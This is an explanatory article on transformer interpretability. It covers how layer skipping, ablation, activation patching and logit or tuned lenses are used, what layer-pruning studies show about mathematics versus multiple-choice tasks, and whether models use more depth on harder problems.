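# What layer removal and depth use on simple prompts can show about how a language model reasons

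## What does it mean to remove a layer, and what is inferred from the result?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each adjusting what the earlier layers have produced. To find out what a particular layer does, researchers often remove it, run the model again and check whether the answer changes. They have used such results to draw conclusions about where in the stack a model arrives at an answer and how much reasoning it can do before it writes anything. Reasoning here means computation in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For instance, naming the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands requires first identifying the country.

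### How a transformer predicts the next token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 (2019) has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and some later models have several times as many. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from and adding to a residual stream, which is a running vector at each token position. At any point, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

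A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which adds a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions to the stream at the current position. In "The capital of France is", the position of "is" holds no information about France until a head moves it there. The MLP works on each position separately and transforms the information collected there.

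After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. This whole process, from input tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass, and it predicts a single next token. To write a sentence, the model repeatedly adds a token to the text and runs again. A model that must answer immediately therefore has only one forward pass before the first token of its answer, while a model that first writes out its intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, has many.

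Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the work of one layer as three equations. With h(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, they are:

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Norm is a rescaling step. The quantity a(l) + m(l) is the layer's whole contribution, and it enters the stream by plain addition.

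### Why a transformer still runs with a layer missing

To skip layer s, an experimenter sets h(s+1) := h(s), which is equivalent to setting both a(s) and m(s) to zero. Layer s+1 then receives a vector of the usual dimension without layer s's contribution, and the remaining layers can run as before.

Networks without this additive form work badly after a layer is removed. In a plain sequential network of three layers, the output is f3(f2(f1(x))). Each layer takes only the previous layer's output, so deleting f2 gives f3 a kind of input it was not trained on. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. In a 15-layer sequential network, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. In a 110-layer residual network, which adds each block's output to a running sum much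 as a transformer does, deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where deletion lowered accuracy modestly.

Their explanation was that a signal can either pass through a residual block or go around it, so a network of n blocks contains 2^n routes from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these routes open. If this also holds for language models, some of their tolerance to skipping a layer comes from the architecture, regardless of what that layer computes.

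Skipping a layer changes more than one term of the sum, though. The final vector lacks a(s) + m(s), and every later layer also receives an altered input and may add something different from what it added before. These later changes can make the damage worse or partly offset it (self-repair). An experimenter sees only the total of all these effects at the output.

### The other tools

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define a component's importance as the gap in performance between the full model and the same model with that component ablated, everything else held fixed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so "removing" a component requires the experimenter to replace its output with something else.

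Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input chosen at random. Skipping a layer is equivalent to zero-ablating its attention and MLP outputs together.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the chosen set of inputs and preserve information that is constant across it. If every input asks for the capital of a country, for example, a component's average output may still encode that the answer should be a city, but not which country the question is about. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information. Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value, since nothing in training makes it mean "no information".

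The choice of replacement value can determine the result. One experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components that a search had identified as responsible for a prediction and replaced all the others. In one model, the prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases when the replacement was zero, 5 percent when it was the mean, and 3 percent when it was a resampled value.

Researchers also differ on what counts as surviving an ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, check whether the most probable token is still correct after the ablation and average the results over 200 test prompts per task. Csordás and colleagues measure how much the whole probability distribution changes, which includes changes that leave the top token the same.

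Activation patching is a more selective kind of replacement. The experimenter overwrites an internal value with the value it takes on a second prompt, chosen to differ from the first in a known respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs "The Louvre is in" and stores the MLP outputs. They then run the Colosseum prompt with one of the stored outputs swapped in and check whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements that differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to components that deal with the landmark. If the stored outputs came from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would point to components that deal with the prompt's language.

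Copying values from the altered prompt into the original one tests which values the model needs to keep its answer, while copying in the other direction tests which values are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result in one direction does not imply one in the other, and that either result applies only to the kind of prompts used.

The logit lens is a way of reading an intermediate layer. It takes the residual stream partway up the stack and applies the model's own output step to it, as though no layers remained:

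LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm(h(l)) · W

where W is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. Reading the stream after 12 of 32 layers is thus the same arithmetic as skipping the other 20.

In some models this works poorly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on a sample passage the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token again. Part of the problem is that a middle layer may represent a feature differently from the last layer, whose format the output step expects. Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

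TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model stays frozen.

The choice of lens depends on what one wants to know. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses the tuned lens because the logit lens can be unreliable in early layers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close the residual stream already is to a state from which the answer can be read. The tuned lens would be less suitable for this because its trained correction would partly substitute for processing that has yet to happen.

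### Four things that "depth" can mean

A good deal of confusion comes from the word depth, which people use for at least four quantities.

The plainest is the number of layers in the stack. GPT-3 has 96, and no experiment is needed to find that out.

Depth can also mean the depth used, which is the set of layers that matter for one output on one prompt, according to a stated measure. The depth used can vary within a single answer. Gupta and colleagues found that when a model completes a factual sentence with an answer of several tokens, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first token typically emerges at a later layer than the tokens after it. Some studies summarize the depth used as a single number, the effective depth, whose value depends on the measure chosen.

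A broader set includes every layer that contributes to any of the text the model ordinarily handles, whether French verse or long division. If one prompt depends on 12 of the model's 32 layers, this set has at least 12 members. It could include all 32, because other prompts may depend on different layers.

Reasoning capacity is the most demanding computation the model can carry out inside one forward pass, over all possible inputs, without writing out steps. The number of layers limits this capacity. As Csordás and colleagues note, information in a standard transformer never loops back to an earlier layer within a pass, so the model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. The number of layers that matter on a particular prompt is much less direct evidence of capacity. Twenty layers might each add an independent piece of evidence for the same token, so that many layers matter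 even though the chain of dependent steps is short. A model may also not need a long chain on the prompts that a researcher happened to test. Curth and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether models that seem to use their depth inefficiently on average might "reserve capacity" for harder tasks.

### One skipped layer and five claims

In an invented example, a model with 32 layers receives the prompt "The capital of France is" and gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.93. The experimenter runs the prompt again but skips layer 20 at every token position, so that h(21) := h(20) and all later layers run on the altered stream. The probability of "Paris" falls to 0.91.

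By the test of whether the top token changed, nothing happened. By other measures something did: the probability the model assigns to all other tokens together rose from 0.07 to 0.09, an increase of more than a quarter. Most people would still say that the answer survived. What they might go on to say about the model ranges from a restatement of the measurement to a theory of how the model thinks:

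1. This output survived this intervention. With the contribution of layer 20 set to zero, the model still ranked "Paris" first on this prompt.
2. The layer is not needed for this prompt. This covers other ways of taking layer 20 out, such as mean or resample ablation, which the experimenter did not try.
3. The layer is not needed for prompts of this kind. Now the claim extends to the capitals of Peru and Mongolia, and presumably to other wordings of the question.
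4. The layer plays no part in how the model answers such prompts. Here the subject changes from the altered model to the intact one. The claim is that layer 20 contributes nothing to the answer even when it is present.
5. The model reasons only shallowly. This is a claim about all the layers and every kind of problem, including problems much harder than naming a capital, and on its strongest reading it is a claim about reasoning capacity.

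The two probabilities establish only the first claim. Each later claim needs its own evidence. In order, the claims require results from other interventions, results from other prompts, evidence about what the layer does in an undisturbed run, and evidence about hard problems and the limits of a single pass. A researcher could repeat the experiment on ten thousand questions about capitals, and have very good grounds for the third claim, without learning anything about how the model handles an algebra problem.

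Published work makes claims at very different points on this scale. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, used zero ablation and mostly looked for the opposite outcome, a large drop in performance. It treats such a drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, not as a faithful measure of their role in the mechanism. Csordás and colleagues went much further, concluding that deeper models use their extra layers only to make finer adjustments to the residual stream, not for new kinds of computation. This is close to saying that the models reason shallowly for their size. Their evidence went beyond layer skipping and easy prompts to include questions that require several facts in a row and mathematics problems graded by difficulty.

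## Is a layer that easy questions do not need also unneeded for hard ones?

Much of the evidence that language models can work without some of their layers comes from attempts to make them cheaper to run. In layer pruning, engineers permanently delete layers and then test the smaller model. Early tests relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, and some models did surprisingly well with a quarter or even half of their layers removed. Later tests required pruned models to write out solutions to mathematics problems, and removing a single layer could ruin their scores.

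### Pruning by similarity

In work that first circulated in 2024, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven open models with between 32 and 80 layers. To choose a block of n consecutive layers to remove, they compared the residual stream entering the block with the stream leaving it, at the last token of a text:

d(l, n) = (1/π) · arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

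This distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. For each block size, they averaged the distance over many texts and removed the block with the smallest average. They reasoned that if a block barely changes the stream's direction, the next layer will receive almost the same input after the block is removed.

In most of the models, the smallest distances were in the deeper layers. The last layer was an exception because it changed the stream a great deal, and the researchers advise against ever removing it. They also had reason to expect deep layers to be easier to remove regardless of what those layers do, because changing a layer alters the input of every layer above it, and a deep layer has few layers above it.

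After the layers were removed, the pruned model was trained briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text, a step called healing. Healing kept the model's own weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to them.

The main test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on general knowledge and problem solving, where guessing scores 25 percent. In the Llama-2 models, accuracy stayed close to its original level until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The same drop came after removing about 35 percent of the layers in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. The often repeated claim that "up to half" of the layers can be removed therefore holds only for Llama-2 among these models.

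Gromov and colleagues suggested that training may fail to make good use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may hold most of the knowledge such questions require. The deeper layers did contribute to other tasks. Even after healing, the same models got steadily worse at predicting ordinary web text as more layers were removed. Llama-2-70B also lost accuracy with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

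ShortGPT, a pruning method that Men and colleagues developed at about the same time, scores each layer separately and removes those with the lowest scores. The score, called Block Influence, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShortGPT keeps up to 85 percent of a model's original accuracy after removing 20 to 30 percent of the layers.

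Other researchers deleted layers to learn how models work rather than to shrink them. Lad and colleagues combined deletion with the logit lens and analyses of attention and individual neurons, and divided the layers into four stages of inference. Sun and colleagues, in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, also reordered layers. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that work as showing that models tolerated such changes on some tasks but were very sensitive to them on others, including multi-step reasoning. So the early results already showed the exception for mathematics and reasoning, although it drew less attention than the number of layers that could be removed.

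### The same questions under a different score

In multiple-choice tests, experimenters often compute the probability the model gives each option and count the highest as its answer, without having the model write anything. Removing layers can therefore do a good deal of damage without changing the score. For example, if the probability of the correct option falls from 0.80 to 0.35 and the other three options share the rest equally, the model is much less certain but its answer is still counted as correct.

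Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two of the scores used only the probabilities of given answers, and these fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was removed. The third required the model to generate text until it reached an answer, and removals in the middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops.

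The benchmark was the same each time, so the difference comes from how the model answered. Reasoning may not account for all of it. A model that writes its answer must also stay on task and use a format the grader recognizes, and removing layers can disrupt either.

There is a similar split in mathematics. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, the most damaging single-layer removals lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, where the same model wrote out its solutions, the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by 0.6 or more. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a model that starts close to chance on a multiple-choice test has little accuracy to lose.

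Some tasks depended on only a few layers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by up to 0.8, while removing any later layer had almost no effect. On the OpenBookQA question set, removing layers did less damage when the prompt supplied relevant evidence than when the model had to answer from memory.

Song and colleagues' results do not settle which depths matter most for reasoning, although they conclude that it relies heavily on deeper layers. In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose removal hurt GSM8K performance most included 6, 23 and 35, which span nearly the full depth of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitive layers were in the shallow and middle parts.

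### Difficulty is a poor guide

Nepal and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-level problems, removing particular layers cut accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. The largest drops came from removing layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, no layer stood out like this, and the largest drops were 10 to 30 percent. The very first layers are a separate case, because without them the models could not write coherent text.

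The models wrote their own answers in all three tests, so multiple-choice scoring cannot explain the contrast. Answer length and grading might explain part of it, because answers to factual questions are short and the grader accepted any response that contained the correct one.

MATH500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and the same layers mattered at every level. Losing a single layer made the model fail even at simple mathematics. Wang and colleagues removed one layer from a different model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The pruned model scored close to the intact one, and in some cases slightly higher. Whether a model can do without a layer seems to depend more on what the task requires than on how hard people find it. Csordás and colleagues directly tested the separate question of whether a model uses more of its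 layers as problems get harder.

Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The critical layers were the same in all four, so training that improved a model's mathematics evidently did not make it depend on different layers.

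Nepal and colleagues also investigated why these layers matter by sorting the token vectors at each layer into clusters and comparing them with the clusters at the first layer. The clusters changed most around the critical layers for mathematics, but hardly changed for TriviaQA. The comparison, which they present as exploratory, used one long prompt per task, made by joining 14 problems or 20 factual questions.

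Even the similarity score behind a pruning method depends on the text used to compute it. Wang and colleagues ran ShortGPT's ranking on Qwen3-8B with different texts. The first three layers ranked for removal were 20, 17 and 21 on general text, but 2, 3 and 1 on problems from MATH500. The ranking for Llama-3.1-8B changed much less. Whether a layer counts as unneeded therefore depends on the task and the score, and a layer that is unneeded for one task can be critical for another.

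### Longer solutions

Wang and colleagues focused mainly on models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Such models usually score higher when they can reason for longer, an effect known as test-time scaling. The team removed up to three layers from Qwen3-8B and up to two from s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, and varied the reasoning budget from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Their hardest test was AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

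With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B solved 35 percent of these problems at the smallest budget and 45 percent at the largest, averaged over three methods of choosing the layer. With two layers removed, those figures fell to 8 and 15 percent. But its accuracy on MMLU fell only gradually as more layers were removed. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that AIME24 accuracy collapses after ShortGPT removes one layer, but they write in their results that removing one layer preserves most of the benefit of longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B's averages fit the second description better. For s1.1-7B, removing one layer badly weakened the benefit of longer reasoning, and removing two eliminated it.

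They also removed each layer in turn and tested the resulting models on AIME24. Almost all the layers mattered, whereas Nepal and colleagues found only a few critical layers on easier mathematics. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points, and small differences between layers may be noise. The two results are still compatible if even slight damage is more likely to spoil a long solution than a short one.

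### Accumulated errors or a missing skill?

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. If each step of a solution is correct with probability p, and errors are independent and never repaired, a solution of k steps is entirely correct with probability p^k. Suppose removing a layer lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97. A one-step question is hardly affected, but the chance of success falls from 82 percent to 54 percent for a 20-step solution, and from 37 percent to 5 percent for a 100-step solution. This could happen even if the layer has no specific role in reasoning, as long as removing it makes every step slightly less reliable.

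Several results do not fit this explanation well. Gromov and colleagues had their pruned Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed roughly flat over a wide range of pruning, much as it had without the written reasoning. If errors simply accumulated with length, accuracy should have started to fall after only a little pruning, as it did on GSM8K. This is not a strong test, though, because writing out the reasoning lowered the intact model's score from about 69 to about 43 percent, and a model may be able to answer many MMLU questions correctly whatever it writes first.

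HellaSwag is another difficulty, since it is a multiple-choice test and pruning hurt it immediately. The sharp peaks that Nepal and colleagues found also suggest that the cause is not a general loss of reliability. We would expect a general loss to follow the removal of any of many different layers, not mainly layer 23.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, which was always a single digit. Across 200 such problems, removing certain layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B caused large drops in accuracy. Errors could not have accumulated over a long solution, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic.

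Pruned models make the same kind of mistake in written solutions. One correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. In an example from Nepal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B without layer 23 correctly set up a problem about reading speed, but then gave 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. A few transcripts cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that removing a layer "critical for mathematical reasoning" may sometimes damage a model's arithmetic while leaving intact its ability to break a problem into steps.

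Layer 23 is not specific to arithmetic either. When Shrestha and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write computer programs, removing that layer sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses. The layer may perform an operation that both tasks use, or several unrelated ones. Removing the whole layer cannot show which.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether their models did worse only because they had started repeating themselves. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely normal when the researchers removed layers at or near the points where removal hurt mathematics and code most. Some removals do produce garbled or endless text, but that does not explain these losses.

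### Removing several layers at once

A model may need a set of layers even if it can do without any one of them. Two layers might supply the same piece of information, so that the model would lose the answer only if both were removed. If one layer only prepares an input for another, though, removing both may do no more damage than removing one.

The total loss from removing layers can differ greatly from a steady loss per layer. Gromov and colleagues found that removing 40 percent of Llama-2-70B's layers lowered its MMLU accuracy only a little, but removing roughly another 10 percent brought it down to chance. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found a steep decline after skipping far fewer layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, kept 82 percent of its GSM8K performance with two layers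 skipped and 42 percent with four. If the second pair had lowered performance by the same 18 points as the first, the model would have kept 64 percent. Interaction between layers may not explain the whole difference, because the method skips the most redundant layers first, so the second pair may have mattered more individually.

Their main subject was LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a sequence of noise and refines all positions together over repeated passes, rather than writing from left to right. With six of its 32 layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94 percent of its GSM8K performance. Its redundant layers were in the earlier part of the network, where the stream changed direction very little through layers 1 to 13. In most of the models that Gromov and colleagues pruned, the smallest changes were in the deeper part.

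Goel and colleagues attribute the tolerance to diffusion training. They support this with Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and still had similar layers after diffusion training. But the comparison includes only one diffusion model trained from scratch, LLaDA, which differs from the Qwen models in more than its training objective. LLaDA's result should not be assumed to hold for models that write one token after another.

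Goel and colleagues ranked layers by how similar each layer's output was to its input, but they allowed for interaction between layers by never skipping two neighbouring ones. Shrestha and colleagues instead removed the layer whose removal did the least harm, then retested the remaining layers in the smaller model before each further removal. After seven removals and some further training, Qwen2.5-7B kept 58 percent of its GSM8K score, against 33 percent when Block Influence was used to pick the layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, Block Influence did better, with 76 percent against 65, so neither method is reliably better.

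### Removal followed by retraining

Skipping a layer at inference, with all other weights unchanged, tests whether the model relies on that layer. Removing a layer and then training the model further, which is called healing, tests whether the remaining layers can learn to do without it, given a certain amount of data and computation. The two tests can give opposite results for the same layers. Gromov and colleagues also tried keeping the last layer and removing the ones before it, starting with the deepest. Llama-2-70B soon fell to near chance on MMLU without healing, but with healing it did almost as well as when they had chosen the layers by similarity. They infer that healing repaired the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and did not teach the model new facts, which is plausible given how little training it involved.

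Healing works less well for tasks that require the model to write. Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models, then trained them on answers written by the intact models. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the layers selected using Block Influence. The scores before pruning are calculated from the other two columns.

| Benchmark | Task | Before (%) | After pruning and training (%) | Share kept (%) |
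|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple choice, knowledge | 68 | 67 | 98 |
| HellaSwag | multiple choice, continuation | 59 | 49 | 83 |
| OpenBookQA | multiple choice, science | 34 | 26 | 77 |
| GSM8K | written mathematics | 79 | 60 | 76 |
| XSUM | written summaries | 21 | 16 | 75 |
| HumanEval+ | written code | 55 | 35 | 63 |
| MBPP+ | written code | 47 | 19 | 39 |

On average, the model kept 90 percent of its performance on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and 63 percent on the four writing tasks. The groups overlap, since OpenBookQA, which is multiple-choice, lost about as large a share as GSM8K, a writing task. MMLU, the benchmark used for the best-known pruning results, had one of the smallest losses.

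Shrestha and colleagues also trained the pruned models on GSM8K problems specifically, adjusting all the weights. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy had fallen from 79.3 percent to 0.9 percent with eight layers removed, and recovered to 51.5 percent after this training. Qwen2.5-7B's had fallen from 89.4 percent to 2.1 percent with seven layers removed, and recovered to 65.2 percent. Mistral-7B, which scored 46.1 percent before pruning, recovered to only 11.3 percent with eight layers removed.

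Recovery can exceed these figures. The more general training behind the table had brought Llama to 60 percent on GSM8K, a higher score than training aimed at that benchmark achieved. Mistral reached 28.5 percent with seven layers removed and reinforcement learning added. If one training recipe fails to restore a skill, another might still succeed.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in reasoning models. Retraining Qwen3-8B on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not fully restore the benefit of longer reasoning. But those solutions came from other models, and Shrestha and colleagues found that training on the intact model's own answers can work much better. For Llama, it raised the average share kept on the writing tasks from 32 to 63 percent.

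Wang and colleagues also tried a lighter form of retraining, at five learning rates. Qwen3-8B without layers 33 and 34, just below the last one, reached 57 percent on AIME24 at the best learning rate, but without layers 17 and 20 it never got above 20 percent. Results varied widely between learning rates, so the exact numbers deserve little trust, but the effect of removing two layers evidently depends heavily on which two are removed.

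Retraining can also make a model appear to reason carefully again without restoring its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed one layer from s1.1-7B using ShortGPT's method, the share of its answers that got stuck repeating the same text word for word rose from 30 to 83 percent, and the average number of times it checked its work on an AIME24 problem fell from 2.2 to 0.9. After retraining, the loops disappeared and the average number of checks rose to 2.3, but the model still performed much worse than the intact model on hard problems.

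Most of these experiments used little training by industry standards. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, is an exception. It was trained on about 94 billion more tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues trained the public version a little more on answers written by an intact model, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the intact base model's score. On single-digit arithmetic, it still scored far below the original's 58 percent. Minitron's developers report better results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions, so even this case doesn't show how much a shallower model could relearn.

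## Do models use more of their depth on harder problems?

To work out 3 × (4 + 5) step by step in a single forward pass, a model must add before it can multiply. Each layer receives results only from earlier layers, so the multiplication has to happen in a later layer than the addition. A longer chain of steps needs more layers in sequence, unless the model has memorized the answer or can use a shortcut. This suggests that a model would use more of its depth on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama and Qwen models and found no sign of it. Curth and colleagues found some evidence of it, using a different kind of problem and different measurements.

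### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They first ran a problem through the intact model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They then ran the same text with one layer, s, skipped, and calculated how much this altered the contribution of each later layer l:

change(s, l) = ‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h′(l+1) − h′(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

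Here h is the stream in the intact run and h′ is the stream in the run that skips layer s. A change of 0 means layer l added exactly what it added in the intact run, so it did not depend on layer s. A change of 1 means the difference was as large as layer l's original contribution. They kept the largest value across token positions and prompts because a model might need some of its late layers only rarely.

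Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly altered what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them. Skipping a late layer still changed the model's final probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the late layers each refine the next-token prediction more or less independently.

They also tested whether later tokens reuse a layer's results, as they might reuse a subtotal. This time they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the change only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top.

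The architecture alone would produce some decline of this kind. A layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and a late layer has few layers above it. The residual stream also tends to grow as layers add to it, so a late layer's contribution is smaller relative to the stream. But we would expect both effects to build up gradually, whereas Csordás and colleagues found a fairly sharp change near the middle of the stack.

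The direction of the contributions changed at about the same point. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases something already there, and a positive value that it strengthens it. Apart from the earliest layers, the layers in the first half of the network mostly erased. From the middle onwards the values were positive, and the logit lens readout began to approach the model's final prediction.

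Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from earlier tokens, and a single later layer gathered most of that information at once. From around layer 40, all the earlier computations seemed to matter. The division into a busy first half and a refining second half is therefore common among the models tested, but not universal.

### The depth score

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues reduced these measurements to a single number, the depth score:

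d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the importance of layer l and both sums run over all layers. The score is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its share of the total importance. In a model with four layers of importance 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is

1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.0

Doubling all four importances doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the score is still 2.0. The score depends on how importance is distributed across the layers, not on the total.

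The score can also stay the same when the number of layers involved changes. Suppose an easy problem depends only on layers 2 and 3, equally, while a hard problem depends equally on layers 1 to 4. Both have a score of 2.5, although the hard problem uses twice as many layers. The score rises only if the balance shifts towards later layers.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for two datasets. MATH contains competition problems sorted by difficulty, which they treated as a stand-in for the depth of computation required. MQuAKE contains questions that chain together a known number of facts, called hops. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops, and the score did not rise with either. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

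With 20 examples per level, differences between individual problems could easily hide a small shift. The importance scores also measured effects on future tokens, so a late layer that helped predict the token the model was about to write, but none after it, would hardly have counted, even though late layers mattered most for that token. In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Csordás and colleagues add OLMo 2 models and cautiously report that they were "unable to find evidence" of models using more depth to combine partial results.

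They did examine a few individual prompts more closely, with a method they call residual erasure, which applies mean ablation to the residual stream at one token and one layer. If erasing a token above layer 20, for example, no longer changes the answer, the model has already extracted the information it uses from that token. If a model works through a sum one step at a time, numbers needed for later steps should stay important until later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the tokens of a simple arithmetic question stayed important until about the middle layer, whichever step they belonged to. The results were less clear for a question requiring two facts, though erasing tokens in the second half of the model again had little effect.

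Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models process everything with a fixed amount of computation, rather than breaking a problem into parts and combining the results. They acknowledge that this does not explain how the models manage to solve such problems.

### Reasoning models and contest problems

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the same methods to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that produces long chains of thought. Their tasks ranged from HellaSwag through GSM8K to AIME24.

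They defined effective depth in three ways, each of which marks a point in the stack:

- the layer where the cosine similarity between contributions and stream turns from negative to positive
- the layer where the difference between the logit lens readout and the final prediction falls below half of its largest value, with the difference measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are
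- the layer where the overlap between the readout's five most probable tokens and the final five first exceeds 0.3

They then divided this layer's position by the number of layers. The table gives the ratios for the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers.

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
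| Top-five overlap | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

No measure of depth varies by more than 0.04 between tasks. Depth is slightly greater for the mathematics problems than for HellaSwag by cosine similarity, but slightly smaller by the other two measures. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model does not use more of its layers for harder tasks.

The differences between measures are much larger. On HellaSwag, the same model has an effective depth of 69 percent by cosine similarity and 97 percent by top-five overlap. The two measures capture different things, since layers may begin to strengthen what is already in the stream long before the output step can turn that stream into the right tokens. Saying that a model "uses 70 percent of its depth" therefore means little without saying which measure was used.

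Some individual values are also unreliable. For the smallest model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the KL measure gives 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME24. The GSM8K value is probably so low because the KL divergence between the readout and the final prediction was unusually large at the very start, so it fell below half of its maximum almost at once. The model is unlikely to finish its computation for grade-school mathematics in the first couple of layers. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable.

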